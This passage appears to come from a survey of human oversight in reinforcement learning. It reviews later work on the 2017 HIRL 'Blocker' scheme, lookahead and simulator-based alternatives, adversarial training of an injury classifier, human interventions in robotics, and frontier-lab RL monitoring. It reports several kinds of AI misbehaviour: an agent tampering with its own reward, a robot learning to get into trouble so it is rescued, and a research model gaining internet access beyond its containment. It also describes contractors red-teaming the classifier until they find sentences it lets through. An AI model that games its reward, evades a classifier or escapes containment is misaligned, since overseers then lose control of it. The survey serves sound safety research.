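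Other methods need less play but achieve less. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards an agent for progress in learning about its surroundings. Its agent reached a non-trivial score within 20 million steps, while an older exploration method needed 50 million. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write small programs that predict what happens next in the game. After a human demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 steps of its own, the agent could plan its way to the first key. This is close to the model-based remedy of 2017, and a person could oversee the agent's 3,000 steps in 40 minutes. However, instead of the raw screen, the agent received a list of objects from software that the researchers had to adapt by hand to each game. The first key is also only the start of Montezuma's Revenge.

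The table gives the time needed to judge every decision in each run. For comparison, it converts the 2017 estimate of 100 million frames into 25 million decisions.

| Training run | Decisions | At 0.1 s each | At 0.8 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k, one game | 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 22 hours |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 2017 estimate | 25 million | 29 days | 231 days |
| Montezuma's Revenge, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* | 20 million | 23 days | 185 days |
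| Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer | 50 million | 58 days | 1.3 years |

The highest scores on Montezuma's Revenge come from a method that would be useless to a live overseer in the real world, where accidents can't be undone. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) explored the game by running many copies at once. Whenever a copy lost a life, their software reset it to a more promising position. The final agents averaged 196,312 points, but the search took 400 million frames per run. In a simulator, a search like this could supply a Blocker with plenty of fatal examples.

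OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a large pretrained model, needed on average no more actions than people did in the unfamiliar games of the ARC-AGI-3 test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A person could check every action of an agent that learns a game this quickly. But such a model has already had a great deal of training, like the pretrained agent in the Pong calculation. If that training also made it careful, the person will see few mistakes from which a Blocker could learn.

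## What later researchers changed in the scheme

### Better training data for the Blocker

A Blocker learns from the mistakes an agent makes while a person is watching, so its training data depends on how the agent explores. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues built on HIRL and tried to improve this data by giving the agent a learned model of its environment. This was one of the six remedies Saunders and colleagues had proposed.

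Their system explores at random for 50 episodes and trains a network to predict the next state and reward. For the next 150 episodes, it plans by using this network to predict the reward of many random action sequences, then taking the first action of the sequence with the highest prediction. A model-free agent then starts from the planner's successful attempts and trains for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocks unsafe actions for the first 25 episodes, or up to 1,000 steps, before a Blocker takes over.

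Prakash and colleagues tested this in two tiny worlds. One was a four-by-four grid with fire to avoid. The other was Island Navigation, where the agent sees a small image and has to reach a goal without stepping into water. For Island Navigation, they compared Blockers trained on data from their system with Blockers trained on data from a model-free agent, as in HIRL. Recall is the share of dangerous actions the Blocker catches, and accuracy is the share of all its decisions that are right.

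| Human-labelled steps | Recall, model-based data | Recall, model-free data | Accuracy, model-based data | Accuracy, model-free data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 98% | 78% | 57% |
| 750 | 92% | 100% | 85% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 89% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Prakash and colleagues report that their Blocker, trained on model-based data, had higher recall on average, but their figures average 98.0% for the model-based data and 98.5% for the model-free data. The new Blocker was more accurate because it stopped fewer harmless moves. Planning may have contributed little to this improvement. According to the paper's schedule, the person finished labelling before the planner started, so the 1,000-step Blocker learned from random exploration, which covers more of a small world than an agent does once it has begun to settle on a route.

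With a Blocker trained on 1,000 steps, the new system caused 7 catastrophes in the four-by-four grid, compared with 54 for a model-free agent with a Blocker. In Island Navigation it caused 22, compared with 157. Part of this difference came from the agent, since the new system also caused fewer catastrophes than the model-free agent when neither had a Blocker, with 49 compared with 162 in the grid and 100 compared with 188 in Island Navigation.

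None of these counts is zero, although the worlds are far simpler than Pong. The grid has 16 squares and four actions, so a person working at the Pong rate could label all 64 combinations in under a minute. In Island Navigation, the Blocker had caught every dangerous action in its held-out test, but 22 catastrophes still occurred, so a perfect test result did not guarantee safety. The test may have been too small, or the agent may have later reached situations that the test did not cover, as in Road Runner.

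### Looking several steps ahead

HIRL's Blocker judges one action at a time, so it can only prevent catastrophes that are locally avoidable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, extended the scheme to dangers that need earlier action. Before each move, their system (MBHI) uses a learned model of the environment to imagine the next several steps under the agent's current policy. Four Blockers score every imagined step, and the system computes

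p = the highest average Blocker score among the imagined steps

If p is above a threshold, a planner searches the model for a safer sequence of actions and substitutes the first action of that sequence.

Two versions of the PuckWorld task show why this matters. A puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area, and its top speed is 0.025 units per step. In one version the puck can change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop immediately. In the other it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs about 13 steps to stop from top speed. A one-step Blocker, which intervenes only when the puck is about to enter the forbidden area, then acts too late for braking to keep it out.

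Xu and colleagues ran HIRL on both versions of PuckWorld and on three simulated robot tasks. It succeeded only in the version where the puck could stop immediately, which confirms the limit that Saunders and colleagues had identified in 2017. HIRL used the same Blocker as MBHI and the same planner for choosing substitute actions, so it most likely failed on the other tasks because it did not look ahead. MBHI caused almost no catastrophes in either version of PuckWorld.

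Even where HIRL failed, it caused far fewer catastrophes than the same learning algorithm without oversight. Xu and colleagues credit their change to the agent's memory, which stored safe and unsafe experience separately so that the agent would not forget the dangers. But the Blocker was also running, so it may explain part of the difference. The agent without oversight kept causing catastrophes even after it had mastered its task, much like the Reward Shaping agents of 2017.

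In one robot task, a four-legged "ant" had to run around an obstacle. A standard agent seemed safe for much of its training because it could not yet walk far enough to hit anything, but then its catastrophes suddenly increased. An overseer who had stopped watching before then would have had no examples of collisions to train the Blocker on.

Foresight did not reduce the hours of human work. Oversight took about three hours for PuckWorld and a robot-arm task, and about five for the ant. Xu and colleagues used the 2017 formula for human time and assumed about 0.1 seconds per label, which implies roughly 110,000 to 180,000 labels. They kept the number down by starting some episodes near the obstacle and by hiding the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not quickly learn to stay away. Hiding the penalty only makes sense if the agent sometimes hit the obstacle during oversight. Such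 collisions are harmless in a simulator, but HIRL's standard of zero catastrophes would rule them out.

MBHI also depends on a designer to choose how many steps ahead it simulates. In PuckWorld, simulating more steps than necessary made little difference to safety, but with too few, the puck could not stop. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the number requires some knowledge of the task. The learned model also has to predict the danger correctly.

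### Replacing live oversight

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, cite HIRL as a rare example of treating safety as a hard constraint, but their method, ReQueST, removes the live overseer. People explore the environment themselves, and the agent learns about danger in a simulator built from recordings of their exploration.

The task was to collect up to three apples in a 3D arena, seen from the agent's point of view. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying not to fall. A neural network trained on their 15,000 recordings learned to predict the next images from the agent's actions. The network could then generate videos of situations without anyone having to enter them in the real arena.

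A contractor watched these videos and drew a curve for each, high where the agent approached an apple and negative where it came close to the edge. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the curves. To find mistakes that an agent might otherwise exploit, Rahtz and colleagues then searched the simulator for action sequences that the reward model scored very high or very low, and asked for curves on those as well. The two rounds of feedback took 10 hours.

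Finally, the agent entered the real arena, where it used both networks to plan its moves. Training ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard RL algorithm. The contractors caused all of ReQueST's training falls by mistake while exploring. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in its best case, but it learned to collect all three apples, while the ReQueST agent collected two on average.

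A second version of the arena gave the agent an incentive to tamper with its own reward. The distance between two blocks determined the reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value and left it unable to learn about apples. Only ReQueST learned the task. Its reward came from the network trained on human curves, so moving the blocks would not have increased it.

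ReQueST needed 170 hours of human work in total, compared with about four and a half for a HIRL experiment. The environments are too different for a direct comparison, but ReQueST clearly still relies on human labour, with people exploring in the agent's place instead of watching it. Twenty people can explore at once, and the researchers can reuse their recordings, but the explorers have to avoid the catastrophes themselves. Rahtz and colleagues point out that few people could do this in a task such as flying a helicopter.

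The method also works best when there is some warning of danger. A person can mark the area near a cliff as bad, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip. The people drawing the curves also have to recognise danger, and Rahtz and colleagues doubt this will always be possible with more capable systems.

### A classifier trained against attackers

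Saunders and colleagues suggested red-teaming the Blocker but did not try it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea on text. The work was independent and does not cite HIRL, but the problem had the same structure. People could judge tens of thousands of examples during training, and then a classifier had to judge far more on its own without missing a catastrophe.

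In their system, a language model continued short stories by one sentence. A "catastrophe" was a sentence that introduced an injury to a character, and a classifier rejected any sentence it classified as injurious. Contractors attacked the classifier by writing injurious examples that it would accept. The team trained it on these examples, on automatic paraphrases of them, and on further attacks that contractors made with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

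| Average time to find a failure | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The attackers took about twice as long, but they still succeeded. The remaining failures were mostly milder. In a small sample, the worst example that fooled the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the final one only implied that a character's father had died earlier. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found cases of direct injury that the final classifier accepted.

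The training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious examples in a test set of about 100,000, so a routine test could not have shown which was more robust. At that rate, about 20 injurious sentences would get through for every million proposed, although an estimate based on two misses is very rough.

Ziegler and colleagues achieved this low rate with an extremely strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless text. A story generator can write another sentence, so these rejections barely reduced quality. In a game, a Blocker that stops a quarter of safe moves could prevent the agent from playing well. The attack times are also a concern for HIRL, because a classifier that a person can defeat in 26 minutes would probably not withstand a search as long as the Road Runner agent's.

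### Human intervention in robotics and driving

Robotics researchers now routinely have people intervene during training, but seldom in the way HIRL's overseer did. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), who cite the 2017 scheme in *MILE*, argue that a robot cannot realistically ask a person to approve every action, because showing someone an action without performing it is difficult and slow. Instead, a person watches the robot, takes control when they expect it to fail, and hands control back afterwards.

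A leading system of this kind is HiL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot arm learns by RL from both its own attempts and an operator's corrections. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested it on five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a memory module, and found that a person controlled the arm for 34.3% of training steps. Their own method, which does not build on HIRL, lets software decide when to intervene and how to recover. It reduced human control to 14.6% of steps and raised average success from 81% to 88%. They report the reduction as 57% fewer human interventions, although the figure measures steps under human control rather than the number of takeovers.

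The rule for intervening shows what it is for. UniIntervene estimates the robot's progress V, which runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end, and calculates

R = (1 − V) × the sum over recent steps of γ^i × (ε − the change in V)

where ε is the progress expected in one step, i counts steps back from the present, and γ makes older steps count for less. When R stays high, the robot has stalled, and the software steers it towards a promising state from an earlier attempt. Nothing in the formula measures danger. A robot making steady progress towards its goal would get a low R even if it were about to hit someone's hand. Deng and colleagues conclude that the main cost of supervising such robots comes from slow, unproductive exploration, and they still want a person available for rare or unsafe failures.

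Their follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), cut human control to 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% for HiL-SERL on a partly different set of tasks. Software replaced most of that human control, since people and software together still controlled the robot for 56% of steps. Much of the software's help came from a task-specific program. When Lin and colleagues removed it on two tasks, the robot never succeeded at either.

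The 0.77% also leaves out the time people spent watching. In the longest task, a person controlled the robot for only about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes of training. But Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety override, mainly for the early stage when the robot might enter unsafe states, and a person has to be watching to use the override. HIRL's formula for human labor includes all of that watching time.

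Human corrections also do not always improve on the robot's actions. In *Q-OIL*, another study done independently of HIRL, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The researchers judged each correction with a separately trained estimate of how close the robot was to success. By this estimate, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. People tended to step in when progress had stalled, and they sometimes had a different solution in mind from the one the robot was learning.

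The study measured progress rather than safety, so these figures do not show that people are poor at preventing accidents. A HIRL overseer's intervention succeeds if it keeps the paddle away from the forbidden strip, even if the point is lost. In Q-OIL, a correction has to help the robot finish.

Q-OIL therefore treats corrections as hints, giving the robot a bonus for actions that a person took, whereas HIRL penalizes actions that a person stopped. The bonus creates a risk similar to the Score Exploit. The robot could learn to get into trouble to be rescued, because ordinary RL also credits the steps that led to a reward. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevented this by keeping a second value estimate that ignores the bonus. Larger bonuses made the robot less successful when this second estimate was left out. Robots trained with the full method learned faster than those trained with competing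 methods and needed about 30% less human effort.

The timing of interventions varies too. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than three seconds. Their learning algorithm treats this variation as noise, but a third of a second could be too late for an overseer who must prevent every catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down, which is not possible with real traffic.

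Driving researchers use interventions in a similar way. Korkmaz and Bıyık describe a method by Li, Peng and Zhou that adds a penalty for interventions to the agent's objective, so the agent learns to need less help. This resembles HIRL's penalty for blocked actions. But according to Zhang and colleagues, such methods assume that human feedback is reliable, and their own timing results suggest that it often is not.

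### Training frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, also oversee RL as it runs. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes automated monitoring of the company's RL runs. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), the company also tightened containment after one of its research models gained limited internet access, and its frontier training now has no live internet connection. Containment limits what a model's actions can affect, so it can work even when no monitor recognises an action as harmful.
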